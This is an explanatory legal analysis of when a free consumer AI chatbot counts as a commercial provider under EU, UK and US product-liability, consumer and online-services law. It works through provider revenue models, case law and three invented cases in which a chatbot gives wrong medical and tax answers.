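# When a free consumer chatbot counts as a commercial service provider in law

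## How free chatbots earn money, and the order in which to ask the legal questions

A free chatbot is an AI chatbot that users pay no money to use, even if the company or body that offers it (the provider) gains from their use in other ways. Most people who use chatbots pay nothing, and this usually makes no difference. But when a free chatbot gives a wrong answer and someone is harmed, a lawyer has to work out whether the provider is a business dealing with a customer or something closer to a stranger who gave a free opinion. Many legal duties apply only to businesses, or apply to them more strictly, and a provider that charged nothing has an obvious argument that those duties do not apply to it.

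Some free chatbots come from companies that are among the most valuable in the world. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was valued at $852 billion in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026). Alphabet, the parent company of Google, took in $127.58 billion in a single quarter, and its Gemini chatbot app has 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Charging users nothing changes a provider's legal duties under some rules but not others, because "commercial" has no single meaning in law. Several of these rules depend on where the provider's money comes from, so this section starts there.

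### What a provider gains from a free user

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's October 2026 announcement *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In early December, OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying subscribers. Faisal (2026) calculates in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that this is roughly one weekly user in twelve. About 92% therefore pay nothing. The share who pay with their own money is probably smaller than one in twelve, because the 100 million includes business subscriptions, which employers normally pay for. OpenAI has not published the split between business and personal subscriptions.

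The share of ChatGPT users who pay has risen, though less steeply than the number who pay. In July 2025, about 35 million people, or 5% of weekly users, had a paid plan, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025), which relayed a story from The Information that Reuters could not verify. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* reported 50 million consumer subscribers, 9 million paying business users and 900 million weekly users. Together, the two paying groups equal about 6.5% of weekly users. According to the story Reuters relayed, OpenAI projected that 8.5% would pay in 2030, which would leave more than nine in ten users paying nothing.

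The most obvious reason to offer a chatbot for free is to sell subscriptions. The free version is a sample without some of the paid features. For example, OpenAI's "dots" are assistants that take on continuing tasks, such as watching for a cheaper internet deal. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, December 2026) lists only paid plans as including them.

Advertising is newer. OpenAI began testing it in the United States in February 2026, on the free tier and on Go, a low-cost subscription. By the end of August it was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and by late October the advertisements were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. Spread over more than a billion weekly users, $1 billion a year is less than a dollar a head. A Plus subscription at $20 a month,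 the price in the Reuters story, brings in $240 a year. On those figures a single upgrade earns as much as the advertising shown to 240 users or more, and the whole advertising business equals about 4.2 million Plus subscriptions. (The comparison is a little unfair to advertising, which had not reached every country by August.)

Advertising revenue is small per user, but it is money that a third party pays for access to the user. Lawyers call the economic return on a service "remuneration", and under some rules it may come from someone other than the recipient. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's past interactions with advertisements, so the user's own words help to make the sale. Free users can opt out of advertisements, but they then get fewer free messages a day, which looks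 much like an exchange.

However, OpenAI kept advertisements in the February test away from sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. The company might therefore earn nothing directly from a question about medicines, even though advertising helps to fund the service. A provider would want a court to consider the single answer, while an injured user would want it to consider the whole service.

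Not every free chatbot carries advertisements. Google places them in AI Mode, the conversational form of its search engine, and its *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) describes further formats. Android Authority's *Gemini’s clean chat interface may not stay ad-free for long* (2026) reports that Google's separate Gemini app had none at the end of April 2026, but that Google was "open" to the idea. A lawyer has to check whether the particular chatbot carried advertisements in the user's country on the date of the harm.

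Providers of consumer chatbots also benefit from users' conversations. They commonly use them to train later models unless the user switches that off, though they commonly promise business customers not to do so. The value of this data is hard to measure. OpenAI lists its sources of income as advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise products and fees from developers who build on its models, and training data would contribute to these, if at all, by improving the model behind all four. The data still matters legally, because a user who provides it has arguably given something in return for the service.

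Finally, a free chatbot can support another product that earns money. According to Xinhua, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the company's AI investments were driving growth in search queries, which were rising at their fastest rate in five years, and search and related revenue came to $63.35 billion that quarter. Pichai was speaking of AI in general, including the AI inside the search engine, so the remark is weak evidence about the Gemini app by itself. The link to revenue is closer for a bundled chatbot, one that comes inside a device, app or subscription that the user obtains for other reasons. The user then pays the provider, but either not for the chatbot or not through a visible charge for it.

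### The legal terms

A person who wants compensation for a wrong answer will usually look first to contract or tort law. Contract law covers enforceable agreements. A free user normally accepts terms of use on signing up, so there may well be a contract even though the user pays nothing, but the provider wrote those terms and they tend to protect it. Tort law covers civil wrongs, including those between people who have no agreement with each other, as when a driver hits a pedestrian.

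Negligence, the most general tort, is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused harm of a kind that the law compensates. The claimant does not have to show that the defendant was paid, so a volunteer who runs a red light while driving a neighbour to hospital is as negligent as a taxi driver who does the same. But the lack of payment can affect whether a court finds that a duty existed, especially where the defendant only gave advice.

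Strict product liability is harsher on the defendant, because the maker of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes even if nobody was careless. Claimants often allege a design defect, a danger that comes from the product's design and so is present in every copy. Because this liability needs no fault, lawmakers and courts have generally confined it to products and to those who supply them as a business. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which extends it to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, keeps a similar condition.

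The professional standard of care is a stricter standard within negligence law. A doctor, pharmacist or lawyer must show the care of a competent member of the profession, while everyone else must show only that of an ordinary careful person. For example, a pharmacist who says that two drugs are safe together without checking for interactions has probably been negligent, but a friend who says the same thing over dinner probably has not.

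Consumer-protection statutes forbid businesses to mislead consumers or treat them unfairly, and public officials can often enforce these laws. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states, who are the states' chief legal officers, filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. The lawsuits are therefore chiefly about what the company told the public, and they use the wrong answers as evidence that it was untrue. On the same day four private individuals sued the company in San Francisco, alleging that its products had harmed them. One company's conduct can thus lead to different kinds of legal claims, each with its own conditions.

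The kind of loss also matters. Pure economic loss is loss of money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. A tax penalty is pure economic loss, but a hospital bill is not, because it follows from an injury. In negligence, courts are much more reluctant to compensate pure economic loss than injury or property damage, partly because they fear that one careless statement could make its author liable to an unlimited number of people for unlimited sums.

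Many of the American decisions on chatbots so far are pleading-stage rulings, in which the court assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the claim may proceed. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is an example. Such a ruling does not find the facts proved or make the provider liable. Newspaper accounts often blur this, and a company that mistakes permission to proceed for a finding of liability will misjudge its legal position.

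### Six questions, in order

With these terms in hand, one can take any free chatbot and any harm through the same sequence.

1. Which rule does the injured person invoke? Negligence, strict product liability, breach of contract and breach of a consumer statute are separate claims.
2. Does that rule contain a commerciality test? This is a condition that the provider supply the chatbot in business, in trade, for remuneration or in the course of a commercial activity.
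3. Is the chatbot a product, a service or information? Strict product liability generally needs a product, and the law is wary of punishing people for publishing information.
4. Which firm in the chain is responsible? One company may have trained the underlying model (the model developer), while another built the chatbot and a third put it into a phone.
5. Does a professional's duty apply, or only the duty of an ordinary careful person?
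6. What do contract terms and statutory shields take away? A statutory shield is a law that protects a class of defendants from claims that might otherwise succeed.

The first question is which legal rule applies, because whether a provider counts as "commercial" depends on the rule. One statute may apply to anyone acting in trade, another only where somebody pays for the service, and a third may depend on whether the defendant is in the business of selling that kind of thing. Ordinary negligence has no such test. A company with a free chatbot may therefore be commercial for one claim and not for another, even when both concern the same answer, without the courts being inconsistent.

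Terms and shields come last because they act on particular claims. A clause in the terms of use may defeat a contract claim but not a claim for bodily injury, so there is little point in reading it before knowing which claims have survived the earlier questions. A claimant who relies on several rules has to go through the list once for each, and will often succeed on some and lose on others.

### Three invented cases

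The cases that follow are invented. They differ in how the provider stands to gain, and the harm is the same in each.

In case A, a for-profit company runs a chatbot on its own servers and lets anyone use it for free. It sells advertising in the chatbot but shows none beside health questions. It also offers a paid plan, which the user has not bought.

In case B, a software company sells a monthly subscription to a set of office programs. An update switches on an AI assistant inside them at no extra charge. The user, who pays for the subscription personally, subscribed to get the spreadsheet program and never asked for an assistant.

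In case C, a non-profit research group trains a model and publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone may download and run it. This is called an open-weight model. The user runs it on a home computer. The group charges nothing, carries no advertising and sells no better version. It never sees the conversation, so it cannot use it for training and could not have stepped in when the answer went wrong.

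In every case, one user asks whether it is safe to take a common painkiller with a prescribed drug. The chatbot wrongly answers yes, and the user suffers an injury that costs $60,000, including treatment and lost earnings. A second user asks the same chatbot about a tax return, follows its wrong advice and loses $8,000 in penalties and fees, not counting any tax owed anyway. Both users are adults, and neither consulted a professional before acting.

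Both mistakes are plausible. The harms that the eight attorneys general allege against OpenAI include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, as Bernard and Hendrix note, though no court has yet ruled on the allegations. The $60,000 loss follows from a bodily injury, while the $8,000 is pure economic loss, so a rule that compensates the injured patient in full may leave the taxpayer with nothing.

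## Deciding whether a free supply is commercial in Europe and the United Kingdom

If the patient in case A lives in the European Union, a lawyer will probably look first at the Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), because liability under it is strict. The directive applies to products "placed on the market" or "put into service", and the test for whether a supply is commercial is part of the definitions of both terms.

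### Free supply under the Product Liability Directive

Placing a product on the market means making it available there for the first time (Article 4(8)). Making it available means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity" so that others can distribute, consume or use it, and it makes no difference whether they pay (Article 4(7)). "Putting into service" covers the first use of a product that no one has yet placed on the market, and that use must also be in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free (Article 4(9)).

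The lack of a price therefore does not decide the question. A court has to decide whether the provider supplied the chatbot in the course of a commercial activity, a phrase that the directive does not define. The recitals, which are numbered explanations that precede the articles, do not bind courts, but EU courts routinely use them to interpret the articles. Recital 26 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives two examples of free supply that counts as commercial: products that a company gives away in a sponsoring campaign, and products for a publicly funded service. These count because the supply still has "an economic or business character".

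The company in Case A easily meets this test because it shows advertisements and offers a paid plan. Its decision to show no advertising beside health questions does not change this, because the definition concerns the supply of the product, which is the chatbot. A single answer may be mere information, which is not a product under the directive. A company that had not yet earned anything from its free chatbot would probably also meet the test if it were giving the chatbot away to win users for a later business.

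The provider also seems to carry the burden of proving that its supply was non-commercial. Under Article 11(1)(a), a manufacturer avoids liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and commercial activity is part of both definitions.

The taxpayer who lost $8,000 would have to claim under a rule other than the directive, however commercial the provider is. The directive compensates for death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data. According to recital 24, pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability.

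### The Danish kidney case

The idea that a free supply can be commercial is older than software liability. Under Article 7(c) of the 1985 product liability directive, which the new one replaces, a producer could escape liability by proving that it had neither made the product for an economic purpose nor made or distributed it in the course of its business. The leading decision on that exemption is the European Court of Justice's *Henning Veedfald v Århus Amtskommune* (2001).

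In November 1990, Henning Veedfald was due to receive a kidney from his brother at a Danish hospital. After removing the kidney, staff flushed it with a defective fluid made by another hospital's dispensary. An artery became blocked, and the kidney became unusable. The county, which owned both hospitals and ran them on public money, argued that it had no direct economic link with a patient who paid nothing. The Danish and Irish governments warned that liability would harm public health systems.

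The Court rejected these arguments. It held that making the fluid was still an economic and business activity, even though taxes funded it. The activity was not charitable, and the county had admitted that a private hospital would have been liable in similar circumstances. The Court also started from the principle that courts must interpret the exemptions strictly.

The Court also considered the county's argument that it never put the fluid into circulation because the fluid never left the hands of its own staff. The Court did not think this was decisive where the person for whom the product is intended has to come into the producer's sphere of control. The user of a hosted chatbot does much the same by connecting to software that stays on the provider's servers.

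*Veedfald* is less clear about charities. The Court implied that a charitable activity could qualify for the exemption but did not explain what makes an activity charitable. A claimant against the group in case C could point to the county's admission and ask whether a company that published the same model would be liable. If that comparison were the whole test, charities could almost never rely on the exemption, because some company nearly always does similar work for profit. More plausibly, the Court gave weight to several facts together, including that the hospitals provided a standing service that the public had already paid for through taxes. A research group funded by public grants is perhaps at slightly more risk than one funded by donations.

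### Open-source software and payment in data

The new directive gives the group in case C a more specific defence. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies non-commercially. Recital 14 describes this as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve. Contributing to such software does not count as making it available on the market, and neither does posting it on an open repository, unless the posting happens in the course of a commercial activity. In principle, a non-profit organisation that supplies open-source software is not acting in a business context, subject to the same exception. This test is somewhat circular, since the dispute is about whether the activity is commercial, but it gives a court a starting point that favours the group.

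An open-weight model is not always open-source software in this sense. Some developers publish weights under licences that forbid certain uses, and many keep back the code and data used to train them. A group with such a licence could not safely rely on Article 2(2). It could still rely on Article 4(7), because a product that nobody supplies commercially never reaches "the market". Recital 14 gives the same reason for the exclusion in Article 2(2). That exclusion therefore changes less than it appears to, and an open-source licence matters mainly because it brings the recital's assurances with it.

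The last sentence of recital 14 supports the opposite conclusion. Under it, the directive should apply where someone supplies software in exchange for a price, or for personal data that they use for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Whether training later models on users' chats meets the data condition depends on three points.

The chats have to be personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A question about the user's own prescription, typed into an account with the user's email address, plainly qualifies. Even if the provider removes names before training, removing them is itself a use of personal data, and its purpose is to build a training set.

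Training also has to go beyond security, compatibility and interoperability, and it usually does. A provider that used chats only to detect attempts to break its safeguards could call that security, but making the next model better at mathematics or conversation serves none of the three purposes. The recital exempts only use "exclusively" for those purposes, so a mixed purpose does not qualify either.

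The hardest question is whether the user hands over the data "in exchange" for the software. Where users can switch training off and keep the same chatbot, the provider can argue that it gives the chatbot to everyone and merely asks for the data. The user can answer that the provider chose to turn training on by default and that most people probably never change the setting. No court has decided this. The user has a stronger case where the provider uses the data for personalised advertising, particularly if people who opt out of advertisements get fewer free messages, as with ChatGPT.

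The condition makes no practical difference to most closed chatbots (those whose makers keep the code and weights to themselves). The exclusion in Article 2(2) covers only open-source software, so it does not apply to them, and a company with advertisements and a paid plan is commercial however it uses data. The condition could matter a lot to a charity that runs a closed chatbot on donations, with no advertisements and nothing to sell. Judged on money alone, such a charity has a respectable argument that it is not engaged in a commercial activity. That argument becomes much weaker if the charity trains on its users' chats. The same would happen to the group in case C if it put its model on a public website and kept the conversations for training.

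### Old chatbots and the new directive

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", until a correction of 7 May 2026 changed it, and many summaries still give the old date. Under that wording, neither directive covered products that came onto the market on 9 December itself, because the 1985 directive continues to apply only to those that came onto the market before that day.

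A directive requires member states to change their own laws, and an injured user sues under those national laws. According to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished with fewer than four months left before the deadline. Twelve other states had draft laws. Those in Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were furthest along and on course to be adopted in the autumn. Seven more states, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps but had not published a draft. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

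Delay matters because a private person generally cannot enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. If Spain misses the deadline and a new chatbot injures a patient in Madrid in January 2027, a Spanish court must interpret existing Spanish law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. The patient might later sue the Spanish state for its delay, but may not have the direct claim against the provider that the directive provides for and that a patient with the same injury in Budapest would have.

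A more common problem will be the chatbot that was already on the market before 9 December 2026 and has changed since. As a starting point the old law continues to govern it, and under the old law it is doubtful whether software supplied online is a product at all. A "substantial modification" can bring it under the new law. Article 4(18) refers first to the threshold in product-safety legislation. Where that legislation has none, two conditions must both hold:

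- the change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it;
- the change makes the hazard different in kind, adds a new one or raises the level of risk.

Recital 39 treats a product as new if somebody substantially modifies it and then supplies it. Recital 40 extends this to changes made through software updates or an AI system's continuous learning, and the relevant date is when the modification is actually made. A chatbot from 2025 that is substantially modified in February 2027 should therefore count as placed on the market in February 2027, although no article is worded quite that way.

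Changing the chatbot's tone or repairing its login page would not normally qualify. Adding a feature that reads users' medical records and comments on their prescriptions very probably would, since it changes the chatbot's purpose and creates a new hazard. Replacing the underlying model, which providers do often, is a harder case. It clearly changes performance, and a provider that has advertised the new model as a major improvement will struggle to deny this. But the provider may have foreseen regular replacements in its first risk assessment, and it will argue that the new model makes fewer dangerous mistakes. If both are true, the chatbot stays under the old law, so a provider that updates carefully may avoid, at least for a time, the strict liability that a careless update would bring.

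The user could argue more simply that a person who first opens an account in 2027 has received a product in 2027. For physical goods, EU product law applies to each item separately, so a kettle that reaches the market next year falls under next year's rules even if its design is ten years old. Nobody knows yet whether courts will treat each new account, or each downloaded copy, the same way.

Modification also affects how long a provider can be held liable. A user normally loses the right to compensation ten years after the product came onto the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. Under recital 58, a substantial modification starts a new period, but an ordinary update does not. The ten-year period may therefore never run out for a chatbot that changes substantially every year or two.

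### Other European tests

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates how companies build and offer AI systems, and does not itself give injured users compensation. Its definition of making available on the market, in Article 3(10), and the one in the Product Liability Directive both centre on supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. EU legislators deliberately draw these definitions from a common set of terms for product laws, as recital 12 of the Directive notes, so a court that finds a chatbot commercial under one will find it hard to reach the opposite result under the other. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained the common terms in its 2022 "Blue Guide" to product rules. The Commission recommends judging each case individually, considering how regularly the supplier supplies, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions,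 and accepts that a non-profit can be engaged in a commercial activity. A group that publishes one model to accompany a research paper is probably not covered, but a group that releases a better model to a large public every six months is more likely to be.

EU rules on online services apply to "information society services", which are services normally provided for remuneration, at a distance, by electronic means and at the user's individual request. In *Sotiris Papasavvas v O Fileleftheros Dimosia Etaireia Ltd and Others* (2014), Papasavvas had sued a Cypriot newspaper for defamation over articles that it had also put on its websites. The Cypriot court asked the European Court of Justice whether an online information service is remunerated if its income comes from advertisements on the site rather than from its users. The Court held that it is. Its answer did not depend on whether an advertisement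 appeared beside the disputed articles, which would make it harder for a provider to separate its health answers from the rest of its chatbot.

The European Court of Justice held in *Tobias Mc Fadden v Sony Music Entertainment Germany GmbH* (2016) that a free service also counts as remunerated where the provider offers it to advertise the goods or services that it sells, because the price of those goods or services includes the cost of the free one. Mc Fadden sold and leased lighting and sound systems and ran a free, open wifi network near his shop to draw the attention of passers-by. Someone apparently used the network to share a piece of music without Sony's permission. A free chatbot that serves as a sample of a paid plan fits the Court's reasoning closely, so case A meets the test through both its advertisements and its paid plan.

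In this case, the businessman wanted his service to count as an information society service, because only such a service can qualify for EU law's protection from liability for what users transmit. A free provider may thus argue that it is commercial when it seeks this protection and non-commercial when it faces a duty, but it cannot easily do both under the same definition.

The meaning of "normally" is still uncertain. The German court in Mc Fadden's case had asked whether the test was what this provider usually does, whether anyone on the market charges for similar services, or whether most providers do. The European Court of Justice decided the case on the service's promotional purpose and did not choose between these tests. If the test depends on what other providers do, even a non-profit chatbot might count, since many companies sell something similar. The group in case C can also argue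 that it offers a file to download and performs no service when the user asks a question.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, uses the same definition. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) describes the Act as covering three categories of information society services. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Act (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had reported 159 million for the six months to March 2026 (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, 2026). The count includes people who pay nothing, and without them ChatGPT would probably have fallen well short.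 The designation presupposes that ChatGPT is a service normally provided for remuneration, although the substantive dispute had been over whether a chatbot is a search engine.

Lorente and Gardhouse had argued that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and online platform, partly because users can build and share their own versions of it. They also thought it should count as a search engine even when it answers from its training alone. The Commission used only the search-engine category. According to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026), OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing the systemic risks of its service, and may be fined if it does not. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that much about how this will work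 for a chatbot will become clear only through the Commission's supervision over the coming months. The law is of limited use to the two injured users. Article 54 allows users to seek compensation for loss caused by a breach of the Act's duties, but they would have to prove a breach, and a single wrong answer about painkillers or tax is not obviously one.

In contract law, the Digital Content Directive of 2019 gives consumers rights when digital content or a digital service does not work as it should. It applies where the consumer pays a price. It also applies where the consumer provides personal data, unless the trader uses the data only to supply the service or to meet legal requirements. Training a later model goes beyond supplying the present service, so a free user whose chats go into training should have these rights. The user does not have to show an "exchange", which makes this test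 easier to meet than the one in recital 14. (The carve-out for security, compatibility and interoperability in that later recital closely follows the one in the Directive's exclusion for open-source software.) Advertising alone does not satisfy the test, so a chatbot that showed every user the same advertisement and used the conversations only to supply the service would be remunerated under *Papasavvas* but fall outside the Directive.

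The remedies suit a free user poorly. The provider must fix the service, and if it doesn't, the user may end the contract, but there is no price to reduce. National contract law determines whether the user can get compensation for the injury or the tax penalty. It may cover the taxpayer's purely financial loss, except where the provider's terms exclude it.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids traders to mislead consumers. A trader is anyone who acts for purposes relating to their trade, business, craft or profession, whether or not the user has paid. The European Court of Justice has read the term broadly. In *BKK Mobil Oil* (2013) it held that a German public health insurance fund was a trader when it misled its members about the cost of leaving, despite its public-interest task. In *Kamenova* (2018), which concerned a woman who had posted eight advertisements on a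 sales website, it listed factors for national courts to consider, including a profit motive, an organised way of selling and greater expertise than the buyer. The group in case C has the expertise and the organisation but no profit motive, so it is probably not a trader. The company in case A clearly is one, so it could be liable for telling the public that its health answers are reliable when they are not.

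### The United Kingdom

In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 implemented the 1985 directive, and section 4(1)(c) of the Act is a version of Article 7(c). It gives a supplier a defence if it has never supplied the product to another person in the course of a business and, where it is liable as a producer, own-brander or importer, it became one without a view to profit. The company in case A meets neither condition. The group in case C probably meets both, unless it belongs to a public authority, whose activities section 45 counts as "business". A state laboratory that gave its model away might therefore have no defence, which is close to the result in *Veedfald*.

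For now this hardly matters for chatbots, because the Act was written for physical goods and probably does not reach software that a user accesses online. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing product liability law. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) raised the question of whether "product" should include software. Under the provisional proposals on its *Product liability* page, the definition would include software and AI systems, however the supplier delivers them, and "supply" would include downloads and other digital means. The Commission would also keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products, so some form of the business-supply test should survive. The consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Parliament would then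 have to legislate, so a change before 2028 is unlikely.

Unlike the rest of the United Kingdom, Northern Ireland has to implement the new EU directive by 9 December 2026 even though it is outside the Union, as the law firm CMS's *Transposition Time* notes. A patient in Belfast may then have a claim over a chatbot's answer when a patient in Liverpool who got the same answer would not.

Of the laws discussed here, only the Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes the absence of payment nearly decisive. Under section 33, its standards for digital content, such as satisfactory quality and fitness for purpose, apply where the consumer has paid a price. They also apply to some content that comes free with a paid purchase, but not to content supplied in exchange for personal data. These standards therefore do not protect a user in Manchester whose chats train the next model, although the EU equivalent would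 protect a user in Munich who gave up the same data. Ministers may extend the section to other contracts if they find significant detriment to consumers. The user in Manchester might also argue that a chatbot is a service, because the Act's chapter on services does not require a price. That chapter does require a contract, however, and in English law each side must provide something of value to form one. It is not settled whether permission to use one's chats is enough.

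### Results for cases A and C

The table applies only if the new EU directive is in force for the chatbot and the user's country has transposed it. It omits case B, where the user pays the provider and the dispute is about what the money was for.

| Test | What makes the supply count | Case A: company with advertisements and a paid plan | Case C: non-profit with a downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
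| Product Liability Directive | Supply in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free | Commercial | Outside, unless the group's wider activity is commercial |
| 1985 directive, Article 7(c) | An economic purpose, or manufacture or distribution in the course of business | Commercial | Probably exempt; less certain if public money funds the group |
| AI Act, placing on the market | Supply in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free | Commercial | Probably outside; regular releases weaken the argument |
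| Online services, including the Digital Services Act | A service normally provided for remuneration, from any source | Remunerated, by advertisers and as promotion for the paid plan | Probably outside; the meaning of "normally" is open |
| Digital Content Directive | A price, or personal data used beyond supplying the service | Inside if the company uses chats for training or personalised advertising | Outside, because the group receives no conversations |
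| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Acting for purposes of a trade, business, craft or profession | Trader | Probably not a trader |
| UK Consumer Protection Act 1987, section 4(1)(c) | Supply in the course of a business, or production with a view to profit | No defence, if the chatbot is a product at all | Defence probably succeeds |
| UK Consumer Rights Act 2015, section 33 | A price paid by the consumer | Outside | Outside |

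## Deciding whether a free supply is commercial in the United States

American law has no equivalent of Article 4(7) of the EU directive, under which a free supply can be commercial. Each state has its own tort law, sales law and consumer statute, with different conditions. If a patient in Florida and a patient in California got the same wrong answer from the chatbot in case A, each would face several legal tests, and those tests would differ between the two states.

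### Free samples and free loans

Most states take their rules on strict product liability from the restatements of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. A restatement becomes binding in a state only when the state's courts or legislature adopt it. Section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts (1965) makes "one who sells" a defective product liable for physical harm, but only if the seller is "engaged in the business of selling such a product". The injured person need not have bought the product, but a supplier that gives it away can argue that it is not a seller.

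Courts accepted early that strict liability for a defective product could apply without a sale. In *Delaney v. Towmotor Corp.* (1964), a manufacturer had lent a firm a forklift truck to try out, and a defect in the truck injured a worker. The federal Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, applying New York law, accepted that strict liability covered the loan. Judge Henry Friendly reasoned that the drafters of the Restatement of Torts wrote about sales because most cases involved sales, not because they meant to exclude a manufacturer that puts its product into the hands of a possible customer.

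The Texas Supreme Court extended this to gifts in *McKisson v. Sales Affiliates* (1967), which concerned a free sample of a hair-waving product. It held that a company that gives out an advertising sample, expecting to profit from later sales, is in the same position as a seller. In both cases the supplier's motive made the transaction a business one. The free version of a chatbot with a paid plan is a sample in much the same sense. Most users never upgrade, but most people who try a free shampoo sample presumably don't buy the shampoo either.

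These two decisions fit advertising less well, because a company can profit from showing ads to a user who will never become its customer. The Third Restatement (1998) fits better, because section 1 covers anyone in the business of "selling or otherwise distributing" products. Under section 20, a supplier "otherwise distributes" a product by providing it in a commercial transaction other than a sale, for example to promote "some other commercial activity". Selling advertising space is surely such an activity. Section 19 adds that a product is something "distributed commercially" and normally tangible, which raises the separate question of whether software is a product.

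Section 20 is plainly meant to include free samples, which weakens any argument by the provider that there is no "commercial transaction" with a person who pays nothing. The commentary to the section has a more useful exception, for things a business lends to customers as a convenience while they are there for something else, such as shopping carts and bowling balls. The users in case A came for the chatbot itself, so the exception does not help that company.

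A free supply must also reach the public. In *Armstrong Rubber Co. v. Urquidez* (1978), the Texas Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability to a tyre that its maker had supplied for testing, because the maker had never released that tyre to consumers. A company could rely on this decision if it let a few hired testers try an unfinished model, but probably not if it opened its chatbot to everyone and called it a "research preview".

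### Occasional and charitable suppliers

Strict liability does not apply to people who supply a product outside any business. The commentary to section 402A gives the example of a housewife who once sells a neighbour a jar of jam. The exception can also protect a large company. In *Sukljian v. Charles Ross & Son Co.* (1986), New York's highest court held that General Electric was not strictly liable for a used industrial mill it had sold as surplus, because it was not in the business of selling such machines. The product need not be the supplier's main business, however, so a cinema that sells popcorn can be strictly liable for it.

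The group in case C could not easily call itself an occasional supplier if it publishes a new model every six months. It would have to argue that its distribution is regular but non-commercial. The text of both restatements supports this argument, since section 402A refers to a business of selling and section 20 to a commercial transaction, and the group has neither customers nor anything to promote. The policy behind strict liability also supports it, because the commentary to section 402A treats compensation as a cost of production that a seller can insure against and spread through its prices. A company can recover that cost from subscribers and advertisers, but a charity without revenue can only ask its donors for more or stop publishing.

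However, neither restatement's main text exempts charities by name, and American lawmakers have not always assumed that people who give things away are safe from liability. In 1996 Congress passed a law that protects those who donate food in good faith for needy people, except in cases of gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Congress would have had little reason to pass it if donors could not be held liable. No comparable federal law covers donated software.

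A few states, including Virginia and Massachusetts, do not recognise strict product liability in tort. An injured user there has to rely on negligence or on warranty, a promise about the quality of goods.

### Warranty without a sale

Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has enacted, contains the main rules on warranty, but these do not readily cover free users. The Code implies a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but only in a contract for their sale by a merchant (section 2-314). A sale requires title to pass "for a price" (section 2-106), and a free user of a hosted chatbot receives no title and pays no price. An express warranty, such as an advertised claim that the answers are reliable, also requires a seller and a buyer (section 2-313).

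A user could argue that the price was data, since section 2-304 allows a price "in money or otherwise", but the objection about title would remain. The official comments to section 2-313 leave courts free to recognise warranties outside sales, and mention hired goods. Section 2-318 extends a buyer's warranty to other people, and even its narrowest version covers members of the buyer's household who suffer bodily injury. A patient who used a spouse's paid account might therefore have a warranty claim, if the chatbot counts as goods, while a patient who opened their own free account would not.

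### Consumer statutes in Florida, California and Texas

Every state has a consumer-protection statute, and most allow consumers as well as public officials to sue. Florida's has one of the broadest definitions of commerce. Section 501.203(8) covers "advertising, soliciting, providing, offering, or distributing" any good, service or thing of value, "whether by sale, rental, or otherwise", and expressly includes the activity of non-profits. This definition seems to cover a free chatbot even if the user gives nothing in return. It may also cover the group in case C, which is outside almost every European test.

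This breadth does little to help the two injured users. Section 501.212 excludes claims for personal injury, so the patient cannot use the Florida statute to recover the $60,000. The taxpayer can sue for "actual damages", but Florida courts generally measure these as the difference in value between what the business promised and what it delivered, and exclude further losses such as a penalty that resulted from relying on the service. That difference may be close to nothing for a free chatbot, which may have almost no market value even when it works.

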